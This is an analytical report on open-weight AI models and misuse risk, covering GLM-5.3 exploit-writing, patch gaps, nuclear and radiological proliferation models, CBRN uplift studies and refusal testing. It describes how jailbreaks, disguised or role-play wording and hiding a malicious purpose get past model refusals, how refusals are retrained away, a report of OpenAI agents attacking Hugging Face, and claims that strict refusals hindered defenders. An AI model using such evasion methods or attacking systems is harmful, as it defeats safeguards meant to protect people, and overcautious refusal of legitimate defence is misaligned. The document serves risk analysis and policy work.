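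For most attacks, nobody has publicly identified any AI tool. An investigator may work out which flaw let an intruder in without learning whether a model helped write the exploit. Anthropic could report its two cases because it had records of its users' requests. Z.AI has no such records when someone runs GLM-5.3 on private or rented machines. CERT-UA could name the model behind LameHug because the malware contained the requests and sent them to a hosting service. An attacker who runs a model themselves and uses it only to prepare an exploit leaves no requests in the exploit or in the developer's records.

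A count of traced attacks will therefore understate the importance of open-weight models. The security researcher Joshua Saxe argues that attackers are unlikely to rely on closed models, where dedicated teams watch for them and block them (Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*). If that is right, the well-documented cases come from attackers who were careless or who did not expect anyone to look. But missing traces are not evidence of hidden attacks. It is better to check whether attacks of all kinds have increased, and then whether open-weight models could explain the increase.

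### Black October

In the second half of October 2026, people began to talk about a "Black October" after a rush of critical software flaws became public, including one known as PHP2Shell and another affecting GitLab, a platform where software teams store their code. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert describes that month in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), citing a rise in reported break-ins and a *Wall Street Journal* report that emergency responders were under strain. On 29 October, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals because hackers appeared to have stolen billions. Lambert thinks cryptocurrency is a poor indicator of new dangers because the industry has a long history of thefts.

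None of these events has been publicly linked to an open-weight model. The timing fits the use of GLM-5.3, whose weights had been available for two months, but it fits other explanations equally well. A disclosure means that someone found a flaw and reported it, and defenders with closed models had been doing that on a large scale since April. A high number of disclosures in a month can therefore mean that defenders did well, provided the flaws are fixed before attackers exploit them.

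Figures for 2026 suggest that attackers have also been busier. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 newly recorded flaws by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck credits AI with most of the increase. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, so the number exploited rose too.

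If the share has held steady at 1.4%, attackers used about twice as many flaws as the year before. At that rate, 100,000 flaws would include about 1,400 that attackers used, while fewer than 50,000, roughly the 2025 figure, would include fewer than 700.

The total is a weak measure because it can rise when companies change how they record flaws, even if the software stays the same. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) explains that Mozilla used to group the memory flaws its own staff found under a single entry and now publishes an advisory for each one. Companies are also free not to record flaws they find themselves.

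The number of exploited flaws depends less on how companies keep their records, so the doubling is probably at least partly real. But the count includes only exploitation that somebody noticed, so better monitoring would raise it. The doubling is also weak evidence about GLM-5.3 in particular, because about eight of the ten and a half months had passed before Z.AI published the weights.

### Anthropic and Lambert

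Anthropic and Lambert have drawn opposite conclusions from GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues wrote for Anthropic on 29 September that the model's lax safeguards "significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors". In their simulated tests, simple tricks got past those safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same tricks did not work on Claude with its safeguards switched on.

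Those percentages matter mainly for people who use GLM-5.3 through a hosting company, since anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. Epoch's Firefox experiment a month later gave better support for Anthropic's claim, because it measured what the model could do against software that people were using.

In early October, when GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month, Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert also argued that if Claude Mythos had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". In Lambert's view, there would have been more security incidents, but the result would have looked more like an acceleration than a sudden jump in risk. People who had warned of a disaster had made a testable prediction, and Lambert expected it to be wrong.

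Black October prompted Lambert to revisit the earlier passage. On 30 October Lambert largely stood by it but admitted to being nervous about it, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for the coming, costly change in how the whole industry maintains its software. Lambert also returned to what the other side had said in April. The podcaster Rob Wiblin had said that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states "would be an actual disaster", while Anthropic had written more cautiously that the fallout from such abilities spreading "could be severe".

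Much of this dispute arises because Anthropic's claim in September was about what attackers can do, while Lambert's was about how much damage they have done. Both claims could be right, since people don't immediately use every ability they have. Saxe points out that AI has been able to write convincing scam messages for several years without transforming how attackers operate.

Lambert's conclusion about April is the weakest part of the argument. When GLM-5.3's weights came out at the end of August, defenders had already spent nearly five months using Mythos Preview to find flaws. A leak in April would have given attackers the same ability before most of that work. A quiet September therefore isn't good evidence about the April warnings, which concerned a release without that head start.

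A month is also a short test, because an attacker has to learn to use the model, build something like Epoch's set-up and choose a victim, and a break-in can go unnoticed for weeks. But if attackers had crippled a country's public infrastructure, as in the most dramatic predictions, everybody would know, whichever model they had used. Lambert notes that two months after the release, the chaos had been confined to the companies that run large digital products. This is real evidence against an immediate catastrophe, but much weaker evidence against a steady growth in ordinary crime.

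Saxe expects growth of that kind, arguing in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that most criminal hacking isn't held up by any one task, so an AI agent that criminals run privately could help with many tasks at once. One person might direct a team of agents through every stage from breaking into a network to spreading across it. Because help at several steps multiplies, there could be many more successful attacks even if none is spectacular. Lambert's "acceleration" and Saxe's "emergency" may describe much the same thing.

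The evidence so far supports Anthropic's claims about what attackers can now do and Lambert's claim that there has been no sudden disaster. It is unknown whether open-weight models have already made ordinary attacks more common, and the available statistics aren't enough to determine this.

### Open-weight models in defence

Defenders can download these models too. Shen (2026), in *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*, reports that Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to contain an attack by OpenAI's agents, which ran on closed models. A company that runs the model itself keeps its records of the break-in private, and no provider can refuse to help during the emergency.

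Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. One incident isn't enough to show who is right. Hugging Face is also an unusual victim because it employs AI engineers and has plenty of experience running large models. A school or a small hospital would have trouble defending itself the same way.

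Other results suggest that the models are useful to defenders more widely. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 about as good as leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering flaws. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that, by the developer Z.AI's own count, GLM-5.3 found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity. Some of the flaws were about 40 years old. Finding such flaws would also help attackers if they did so before defenders.

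Saxe thinks defenders are more likely than attackers to find vulnerabilities first, because they outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and can check their software before they release it. Saxe also argues that defenders have more to gain from a new tool, since skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation by traditional means. This argument is plausible for large software companies, but it depends on defenders adopting the tools and acting on what they find, and defenders vary widely in how well they do that.

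### The head start and the backlog

Mozilla is the best example of a defender that used its early access well. Willison (2026) quotes Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, who wrote of the first results with Mythos Preview that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." Mozilla found 271 flaws with the model and fixed them all in a single release, Firefox 150, in April.

According to Antipov, Mozilla began using advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI in February, and by the end of October it had released more than seven times as many security fixes as in the same period of 2025. The pace has stayed high. Arghire (2026) reports in *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* that Firefox 159 contained 167 security fixes and that week's Chrome update contained 52.

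Anthropic wanted Project Glasswing to give defenders this kind of head start. Z.AI did something much smaller with GLM-5.3. Axios reported that it delayed releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. Mozilla needed months to work through the flaws in its software, even with a large security team and the best model available, so most organisations can do little in two weeks.

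Elsewhere, finding flaws has gone much faster than fixing them. In November, Infosecurity Magazine reported on VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public list of flaws that AI had found. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% had a recorded fix. Some maintainers may have fixed flaws that the list doesn't yet show, but the gap is so wide that slow record-keeping probably doesn't explain all of it.

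Many of the maintainers who receive reports of software flaws are volunteers. A company that uses AI to find a flaw in an afternoon may create days of work for a maintainer, who has to confirm the flaw, fix it without breaking anything else, and release a new version. In the meantime, an attacker with a similar open-weight model can look for the same flaws. These projects are short of maintainers' time, and a model that is better at finding flaws can make the shortage worse unless it also helps write and check the fixes.

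Once a fix is published, attackers can use it to find the flaw and exploit it during the patch gap, before users install the update. Cornelißen mentions a maintainer of the programming language OCaml whose proposed security fix somebody scanned within ten minutes. Nobody has said which tool they used, but the case shows that a small project can't rely on its changes going unnoticed.

### Closing the patch gap

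Defenders can respond by shipping fixes sooner. Firefox users used to wait about a month for the next main version, but in July Mozilla announced that it would double the pace (Sood, 2026, *Firefox is doubling its update pace*). The new schedule began in September, and both Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. Epoch doubts that this is fast enough, since its exploits took less than two days. Browsers also need a few days of testing before a release, and some users delay installing it. In September and October, GLM-5.3 was faster than the new schedule six times.

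Epoch also advises developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and to avoid publishing several at once if an attacker could chain together the flaws they fix. Mozilla has adopted part of this advice by once again keeping its regression tests secret until the release. These tests are small programs that check whether an old bug has come back, and they can show an attacker exactly how to trigger it.

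Mozilla also plans to publish fixes for flaws inside the sandbox at different times from fixes for flaws that let an attacker escape it. An attacker needs one of each, so someone who studies the public code would find only half of a working attack. Mozilla has not said when this will start, and Holley says it means coordinating several development processes without slowing the repairs.

In Epoch's experiment on the latest versions of Firefox, GLM-5.3 took one flaw from the public code and found the unpublished one itself. Staggering works only if the unpublished flaw is hard to find, so it depends on Mozilla searching its own code with stronger models first. But the flaw that GLM-5.3 kept rediscovering had survived months of such searching.

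A column in Lawfare argues that governments should prepare for anyone being able to run a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. It contends that nobody can keep dangerous models away from criminals, and that governments should put more effort into securing public and private systems. Fixing software flaws faster protects people whether an attacker uses an open-weight or a closed model. But it does little for someone whose router hasn't had an update in a year, and each new open-weight model makes that router's remaining flaws easier to exploit.

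## Nuclear weapons: knowledge is easier to get than material

A nuclear weapon design is useless without fissile material, which a model cannot supply. By contrast, someone who gets a browser exploit from a model can run it on a test machine and quickly see whether it works. Lack of fissile material usually stops terrorist groups from building a nuclear weapon. Governments can produce the material themselves, so a model matters to them if it makes the work faster or easier to hide.

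### Why material is the limiting step

Building a nuclear weapon has four broad stages: obtaining fissile material, designing a device, manufacturing it, and delivering it to a target. The first stage costs by far the most. By the end of 1945, the Manhattan Project, which built the first American bombs, had spent about $1.9 billion. More than 80% of that went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, the sites that produced the uranium and plutonium, and about 4% went to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs.

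Mined uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3% to 5%, and weapons programmes usually aim for about 90%. The two main forms of uranium are chemically almost identical and differ in weight by about 1%, so an enrichment plant has to repeat the separation many times, usually in thousands of centrifuges. Plutonium barely exists in nature. It forms inside reactor fuel, and a reprocessing plant must use heavy shielding while separating it from highly radioactive waste.

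Enrichment and reprocessing plants are hard to hide. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) explains that they produce detectable emissions or need large, visible buildings, while a small laboratory can be enough for the final work on a weapon. Inspectors therefore watch the material most closely.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect and monitor their civilian nuclear sites, using audits, seals and cameras. The IAEA also publishes "significant quantities", the approximate amounts of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. These are 8 kilograms of plutonium or, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235. In a plant that separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year, 8 kilograms is 0.1% of the output.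 An accounting error could hide a loss that small, so inspectors need cameras and seals as well as records.

Export controls add another barrier. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which includes nearly 50 governments, keeps lists of nuclear equipment and of ordinary industrial goods that could serve a weapons programme. Members agree to require export licences for both.

States have got past these barriers. Iraq ran a large secret programme that inspectors mostly missed until 1991. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan ran a network that sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Syria had nearly finished a secret reactor when Israel bombed it in 2007. The buyers and builders were all governments with territory, money and years to work.

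A group without state backing would have to steal or buy the material. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) cites a database that lists 23 known thefts or illicit transfers of the most dangerous nuclear materials. Authorities recovered the material in 19 cases, so the thieves may have succeeded in the other four, or about 17%. The database can't include thefts that nobody noticed, so the real success rate could be higher.

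### Radiological devices

The maker of a radiological device, or "dirty bomb", doesn't need an enrichment plant, because hospitals and factories use strong radioactive sources and sometimes lose track of them. In 1987, scavengers in the Brazilian city of Goiânia took apart a radiotherapy machine from an abandoned clinic. The radiation killed four people, and the material contaminated about 250. That was an accident, but it gives some idea of the harm a dirty bomb could do, which is far less than that of a nuclear explosion.

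Deliberate attacks have mostly failed. Gupta and colleagues cite a second database, which lists 42 plots to release radioactive material. The plotters carried out three of them, and the worst of the 42 caused 50 casualties.

A model's advice could matter more for a radiological weapon than for a nuclear one, because the limiting step is easier. A plotter has to find a radioactive source, get past its security and avoid a fatal dose, and a good plan helps with all three.

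### How much secrecy protects a design

In 1964, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California began testing whether a country with few resources could design a nuclear weapon without access to secrets. It called the project the Nth Country Experiment, because nobody knew which country would be next to get the bomb. The laboratory gave the job to two young physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, and Robert Selden joined a year later. They could use published literature and the laboratory's computers, but nothing classified. Pipkorn left in 1966, and Dobson and Selden finished a plutonium design about three years after the project began.

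The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, reports that the design was detailed enough for a machine shop to build. The physicists had chosen a difficult type of weapon, partly because it was more interesting. They acknowledged that a simpler uranium design would have taken much less time. At the end, senior weapons designer James Frank told them that their device would have exploded with a force "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima".

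In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, the historian Wellerstein (2012) argues that the surviving evidence does not support such confidence. Censors have removed the official assessment's conclusions. In the remaining fragments, Livermore's calculations differ from two of the physicists' numbers, and the reviewers call the physicists' confidence in the expected yield unwarranted. Frank's remark comes from what Dobson remembered decades later.

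Records the National Security Archive has since published slightly strengthen the case that the experiment succeeded. A State Department notice from the time calls the design "workable", and Frank told official audiences that the experiment had succeeded. But the technical assessment is still secret, so outsiders can't check either statement.

Wellerstein thinks the hardest part of design since the Manhattan Project has been knowing whether a weapon will work. The American and Soviet laboratories gained their confidence from thousands of test explosions. A model could give a newcomer the same published physics that Dobson and Selden used, and do the calculations faster, but it could not run a test explosion. A designer who ran one would probably reveal the whole programme. An AI agent that writes exploits, by contrast, can test them and fix what fails. Uncertainty about a nuclear weapon's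 performance matters less to terrorists, who could kill many people even if it performed far below its design.

The experiment also shows that design is a small part of the work. The National Security Archive quotes an appendix that put the cost of a reactor and processing plants at about $60 million in 1960s prices, plus $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff. The facilities would have supported five to ten weapons a year. Designing the first weapon took about three person-years. But Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have done it, since those in the experiment were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

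In 1979, the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how hydrogen bombs work. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, the government used the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 to stop publication. It argued that facts that were already public could become dangerous when combined. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren, 1979), the judge accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, but he thought it could help a medium-sized country develop a hydrogen bomb faster by showing it which approaches to avoid.

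That September a newspaper printed a letter with similar information, and the government dropped the case. The Progressive ran the article in November. Christianson writes in *U.S. v. The Progressive* that the article contained little more than a general description and lacked the technical detail a designer would need.

The case is better evidence of how hard it is to suppress published information than of how dangerous the information was. A hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off, so only a state that could already obtain fissile material could have used Morland's article. But the government's argument applies directly to language models, which are very good at putting scattered facts together. The Department of Energy seems to take the same view of the Nth Country Experiment. It still withholds the list of publications that the physicists read, although all of them were public.

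Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that failed with botulinum toxin, had money and scientists but never came close to a nuclear weapon. In 1993 it bought a sheep station in Western Australia and looked for uranium there. It also sought nuclear technology in Russia. It eventually turned to chemical and biological weapons, and in 1995 it released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground. In their RAND report *Aum Shinrikyo, Al Qaeda, and the Kinshasa Reactor*, Daly, Parachini and Rosenau conclude that great resources do not guarantee that such a group will succeed. They add that Russian materials and expertise were more secure than many Western analysts had alleged, and that even sophisticated terrorists have fallen for scams when looking for nuclear material.

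A current model could have warned the cult that turning uranium ore into a bomb takes years and an industrial plant. It might also help a buyer spot a fraud. Better advice would have saved such groups time and money, but they would still have had no fissile material. That advice might even have made them more dangerous by leading them to turn to biological or chemical weapons sooner.

### How a model could help a state

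A state can build the plants, but this takes years, and others could stop it in that time. Allison and Herzog describe how models could help less experienced staff plan enrichment plants, simulate reactors and work through the final stages of developing a weapon. Combined with 3D printing, models could also help a country make parts that export controls prevent it from buying. Simulation can replace some physical tests that others might notice.

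A developer can make a model more useful to weapons engineers without intending to, by improving the mathematics, coding and scientific reasoning that customers pay for.

A faster programme is also easier to keep secret. Suppose inspectors and intelligence agencies have a 20% chance each year of discovering a secret programme. A ten-year programme then has an 11% chance of staying hidden (0.8¹⁰), and a five-year programme has a 33% chance. The 20% figure is invented, but the example shows how a model that halved the time needed could roughly triple a state's chance of finishing in secret, even if it didn't help the state hide anything.

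A government can ask an open-weight model about enrichment on its own computers, whereas asking a closed model gives a foreign company a record of its interest. It can also retrain the open-weight model on its own secret data. A procurement network that buys parts through front companies could also run such a model privately to find suppliers or prepare paperwork.

There are good reasons to expect less than this. Allison and Herzog cite the political scientist Montgomery, who suggests that states may struggle to bring new technologies into their nuclear programmes because the work is complex and their institutions are weak. Allison and Herzog reply that AI is different because people already use it everywhere, and compare it to Ukraine's drone racers, who became the core of its military drone force. The comparison is not very convincing, because a drone pilot can crash, learn and try again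 the same day, while a nuclear engineer may wait months for equipment to arrive.

States with serious nuclear ambitions already employ physicists and engineers. A model probably helps a country most if it has money and some industry but too few specialists. Inspectors can also use AI. Intelligence agencies use pattern-recognition software to search trade and shipping records, and the organisation that monitors nuclear tests uses machine learning to tell explosions from earthquakes.

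### A calculation of concealment against detection

Allison and Herzog turned this contest into a numerical model. It gives would-be proliferators a score for the tools available to them, including AI and 3D printing, and gives the inspectors and agencies looking for them another. The difference is the Relative Advantage Index (RAI):

RAI = proliferators' score − detectors' score

In 2025 the scores are 20 and 50, so detectors lead by 30 points. The chance that they discover a secret programme is

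Pr(detection) = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(κ × RAI))

where κ is 0.4. With a 30-point lead, detection is practically certain. When the scores are equal it is 55%, and it never falls below 10%. An earlier version of the formula in the article has the opposite sign, which would make detection least likely when detectors were furthest ahead. The version above is the one that matches the article's results.

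The next formula adds up the attempts that nobody detects over ten years:

R(10) = ∫₀¹⁰ λ × [1 − Pr(detection)] dt

Here λ is the number of secret attempts per year across the whole world. It starts at 0.05, or one every 20 years. R(10) is an average, so Allison and Herzog convert it into the probability of at least one undetected attempt:

P(10) = 1 − e^(−R(10))

If R(10) is 0.40, for example, P(10) is 33%.

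The model limits what AI can speed up. Allison and Herzog write that even superintelligent design tools would face constraints from physics and from how much material a plant can process. They represent this by capping the proliferators' score at 120. The score grows quickly at first and then levels off:

proliferators' score after t years = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

The growth rate g has three values. The tools at first double in power about every three years in "Limited AI", every 25 months in "Disruptive AI", and every seven months in "Transformative AI". Detectors get either two modest upgrades that add 9 points in total or a "moonshot" of three large upgrades that add 32. Combining the three growth rates with the two sets of upgrades gives six scenarios. Allison and Herzog then rerun all six with opportunism, which lets λ rise to as much as four times its starting value once proliferators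 have a large lead.

| P(10) | Modest upgrades | Moonshot | Modest upgrades, opportunism | Moonshot, opportunism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| Disruptive AI | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative AI | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Without opportunism, the results depend almost entirely on when proliferators overtake detectors. Nearly every attempt fails before then, but about 90% go undetected afterwards, which adds 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 to R(10) each year. With Limited AI and modest upgrades, proliferators overtake detectors after about 6.3 years, and the remaining 3.7 years give 3.7 × 0.045 ≈ 0.17, which matches the article's figure. With Transformative AI, they overtake after 1.1 years, and the remaining 8.9 years give 8.9 × 0.045 ≈ 0.40.

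In the model, proliferators always overtake detectors in the end, because their cap of 120 is about twice the 59 points that detectors reach with modest upgrades. If the cap were 50, proliferators would never pull ahead and the risk would stay close to zero. The cap represents the difficulty of getting material, but it is set too high to stop anyone. The model assumes that better tools can overcome the material barrier, so its results can't be used as evidence that they will.

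The moonshot succeeds with Limited AI only because the count stops at ten years. Under the same formula, proliferators would move ahead about four months later unless detectors improved again.

The rate of attempts, λ, is also a judgement. Allison and Herzog assume that about ten technically advanced states each have a 0.5% chance per year of starting a secret programme, which gives a combined rate of about 0.05 a year. As a check, they count four programmes uncovered in the 34 years from 1991 to 2024. Two of these had begun before 1991, and the other two give a similar rate of 0.06 a year. But this count leaves out any programmes that stayed hidden. When there is no opportunism, R(10) is proportional to λ.

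The article's discussion of its inputs includes one mistake that affects its advice, the claim that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios. By the article's own formula, the share of attempts that escape detection would fall only from 90% to 85%, which cuts the risk by about 6%.

Allison and Herzog present their model as a way to structure the discussion, not as a forecast. It is useful for that because it shows why slow, occasional improvements in detection could fall behind tools that improve continuously. But P(10) is not the probability that another country gets the bomb, because an undetected attempt can still fail and the model has no separate step for producing material or making a weapon work. Allison and Herzog also recommend extending export controls to open-weight models that someone could retrain for weapons work.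 The case for this depends on how much AI models really help, which the calculation takes as given.

### What testers have published

OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, from March 2023, is an early public account of testing a model for help with nuclear weapons. Outside experts tried to get its help with nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. They found that the model could shorten research by collecting public information that was hard to find, and that it suggested suppliers more likely to break American export rules. It also gave vague or wrong answers, more often when the answers were long, and OpenAI concluded that access to the model was not enough for anyone to make a weapon. GPT-4 is now far out of date, but the finding about suppliers still matters because export controls are meant to block such purchases.

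Gupta and colleagues, who work mainly at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, ran the largest recent experiment. They recruited 527 red teams, their term for participants playing attackers, to write plans for one of four kinds of attack. Some used an unnamed model that had not yet been released, and others used only the internet. One group planned without the model on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved a model.

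The nuclear task left out weapon design. The 135 nuclear participants, who had taken at most two courses in the subject, played a smuggler with $75,000 who had to obtain enough fissile material for one weapon and take it across a border. The radiological participants played a lone attacker with $7,500 at a public event.

| | Nuclear | Radiological |
|---|---|---|
| Material uplift from the model | No | Yes |
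| Model's instructions rated expert level or better | 26% | 68% |
| Estimated chance of delivery with the model's help | 8% | 23% |
| Success rate in past cases | 17% | 7% |

The model made no meaningful difference to the nuclear plans. This is useful evidence about terrorism because the task included the limiting step, getting the nuclear material. It is weak evidence about states, which would not be limited to a $75,000 budget. The evidence is also limited because the plans took a day or two to produce and nobody tried to carry them out.

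The radiological result also deserves caution, because Gupta and colleagues required a substantial, statistically significant improvement in both new and revised plans but mention a significant radiological effect only for new ones. The separate comparison with past cases can't show that the model caused the difference, because it compares an expert's guess about a plan with what real plotters achieved.

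Amazon responded with extra training and an updated content filter, and the model then fell below the limits. Neither change would reliably protect an open-weight model.

A single CBRN score would have hidden the difference between the nuclear and radiological results. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) has a section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the automated tests it describes cover biology and chemistry. They include 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 408 on chemistry.

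Since April 2024, Anthropic has worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the American nuclear arsenal. NNSA staff spent a year questioning Claude in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that distinguish weapons work from ordinary questions about energy, medicine or policy, and Anthropic used the list to build a classifier. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) dates the announcement of this work to 21 August 2025.

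In tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. Those figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons*, there were more than 300 prompts in total, so probably only about 80 were harmless. With a sample that small, the true rate of wrongly flagging harmless prompts could still be almost 4%.

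When misuse is rare, even a small error rate can produce more false alarms than real detections. If one in 1,000 conversations about nuclear subjects were harmful, and the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the others, it would raise about ten false alarms for each real case. Once it was running, the classifier flagged some innocent conversations about events in the Middle East. Anthropic found that a second step, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was there.

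This is evidence about how well Anthropic can recognise nuclear questions, not how much Claude could help answer them. Anthropic's announcement does not include the results of the NNSA's year of testing.

### Missing results for open-weight models

The main published assessments of open-weight models in 2026 give no separate nuclear result. CAISI tested GLM-5.2's hacking ability and the model's safeguards on hacking and biology. Reflection AI rated Beam's risk as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, hacking and loss of control, but did not rate it for nuclear weapons. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 covered hacking. Thinking Machines reported a single conclusion for all chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) tasks. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point notes that CAISI's agreements to test American companies' models before release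 cover hacking, biology and chemical weapons.

Some tests that report nuclear results instead measure how often models give unsafe answers. In *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) sent ten models 200 harmful requests, 50 each for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, along with requests from an existing test. They asked directly, then in disguised wording, and then inside nested fictional role-play. The median rate of unsafe answers was 55.1% for nuclear requests and 71.3% for chemical ones. Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, gave unsafe answers to 17% of direct requests and 86% of those in role-play.

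Two people labelled each answer safe or unsafe. Their labels agreed well, but they were judging whether an answer looked dangerous, not whether it was correct. A confident answer full of mistakes counts as unsafe, although it could waste a weapon builder's time. CAISI gives a similar warning about its own biology safeguards test, which it says assesses "compliance and detail, not accuracy". Kumar and colleagues also didn't compare people who had the answers with people who had only a search engine, so their study can't measure uplift.

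Refusal rates matter even less for an open-weight model, because the important measure is whether its answers are correct. Tests of general nuclear science, such as *NuclearQAv2* (2026), measure competence, but knowing how reactors work is far from enough to build a weapon.

Secrecy law explains much of the gap. In the United States, information about nuclear weapon design is "born classified", meaning that it is secret from the moment someone creates it. The rule covered what the Nth Country physicists worked out from public sources. A biologist can write a difficult question about viruses and other biologists can check the answer against published papers, but an AI company usually can't do the equivalent for weapon design. Writing a realistic question or marking the answer may require classified knowledge. A tester who got a correct design out of a model might not be able to publish it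 legally.

The same problem affected Anthropic's work with the NNSA. The agency had to prepare a list of warning signs that people outside the classified system could see, and Anthropic would not hand over its users' conversations, so they used artificial prompts. This let them publish the classifier's accuracy without revealing what a dangerous answer contains.

Secrecy probably slows down proliferators, and even the National Security Archive, which campaigns for openness, finds it hard to fault the protection of design information. But secrecy also keeps outsiders from knowing whether a model was tested and, if it was, whether the result was reassuring or alarming. The lack of a published nuclear result for GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro is therefore no reason to think these models are either safe or dangerous. The better reasons for reassurance about terrorists, which don't depend on model tests,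 are that fissile material is scarce, states guard it, and most known thieves have failed to keep it.

For states there is less to rely on, and a useful test would have to measure whether a model helps trained engineers with production, purchasing or concealment. Open weights would make such a test easier in one respect, because a national laboratory can run the model on its own secure network without the laboratory and the developer having to share secrets. The laboratory could publish a simple rating and keep the questions and answers classified. American or other government laboratories may already have run tests like this, but any results are not public.

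## Which safeguards can survive release in each domain

Anyone who downloads a model can switch off any safeguards that run alongside it and retrain the model. A developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests or leave dangerous knowledge out of it, and can try to make either measure harder to undo. How well this works depends largely on whether the danger comes from specific facts or from a general skill.

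### Refusals in GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

Refusals matter most for people who use a model as its developer released it. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with 30 requests for help with computer attacks, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks (prompts written to trick a model out of refusing). The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

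CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten exploit-building tasks with no openly malicious purpose, and it refused none of them. An attacker can therefore avoid most refusals by not revealing a malicious purpose. The same difficulty applies to closed models, as Anthropic notes in explaining the safeguards on Claude Fable 5.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested, though less often than the other Chinese ones. CAISI used only prompts and did not alter the weights, so it describes these results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

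SaferAI's results, published in August 2026, were worse. According to The Next Web, which relied on TechCrunch's account, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, and its abilities in both areas were only a few months behind those of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The hacking result fits CAISI's if SaferAI's tasks, like the exploit-building ones, did not state a criminal purpose. The biology results are harder to compare without seeing the questions.

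Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. Such refusals also hinder defenders. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 after a commercial model refused to help during the break-in. The developer of a closed model can relax its safeguards for vetted customers. Baptista and Chen describe Anthropic's restricted Mythos model as Claude Fable 5 without the hacking safeguards. A developer that publishes weights must choose one level of caution for everyone, and strict refusals mostly hinder people who are unwilling or unable to remove them.

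Z.AI said it had added protections to GLM-5.3, but critics quoted by Reuters doubted that they would hold after release. Fasano and colleagues found that simple tricks got past these protections most of the time, even without any change to the weights. A security consultant cited by Axios said hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily GLM-5.2 could be jailbroken. The consultant's account is weaker evidence than a test, and CAISI found the model moderately robust to public jailbreaks, but hackers may have had better ones.

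Many users don't need a jailbreak at all. Hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without refusals have appeared since its release, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

Safeguards on closed models also fail. The Next Web reports that the safety organisation FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But xAI and Google can block a jailbreak for all users once they know about it.

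Companies that host open-weight models can restore some of this protection. In August the French company Mistral released Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that screens text and images against rules written in plain language. A hosting company could run it alongside GLM-5.3, but criminals running their own copies of the model would have no reason to use it.

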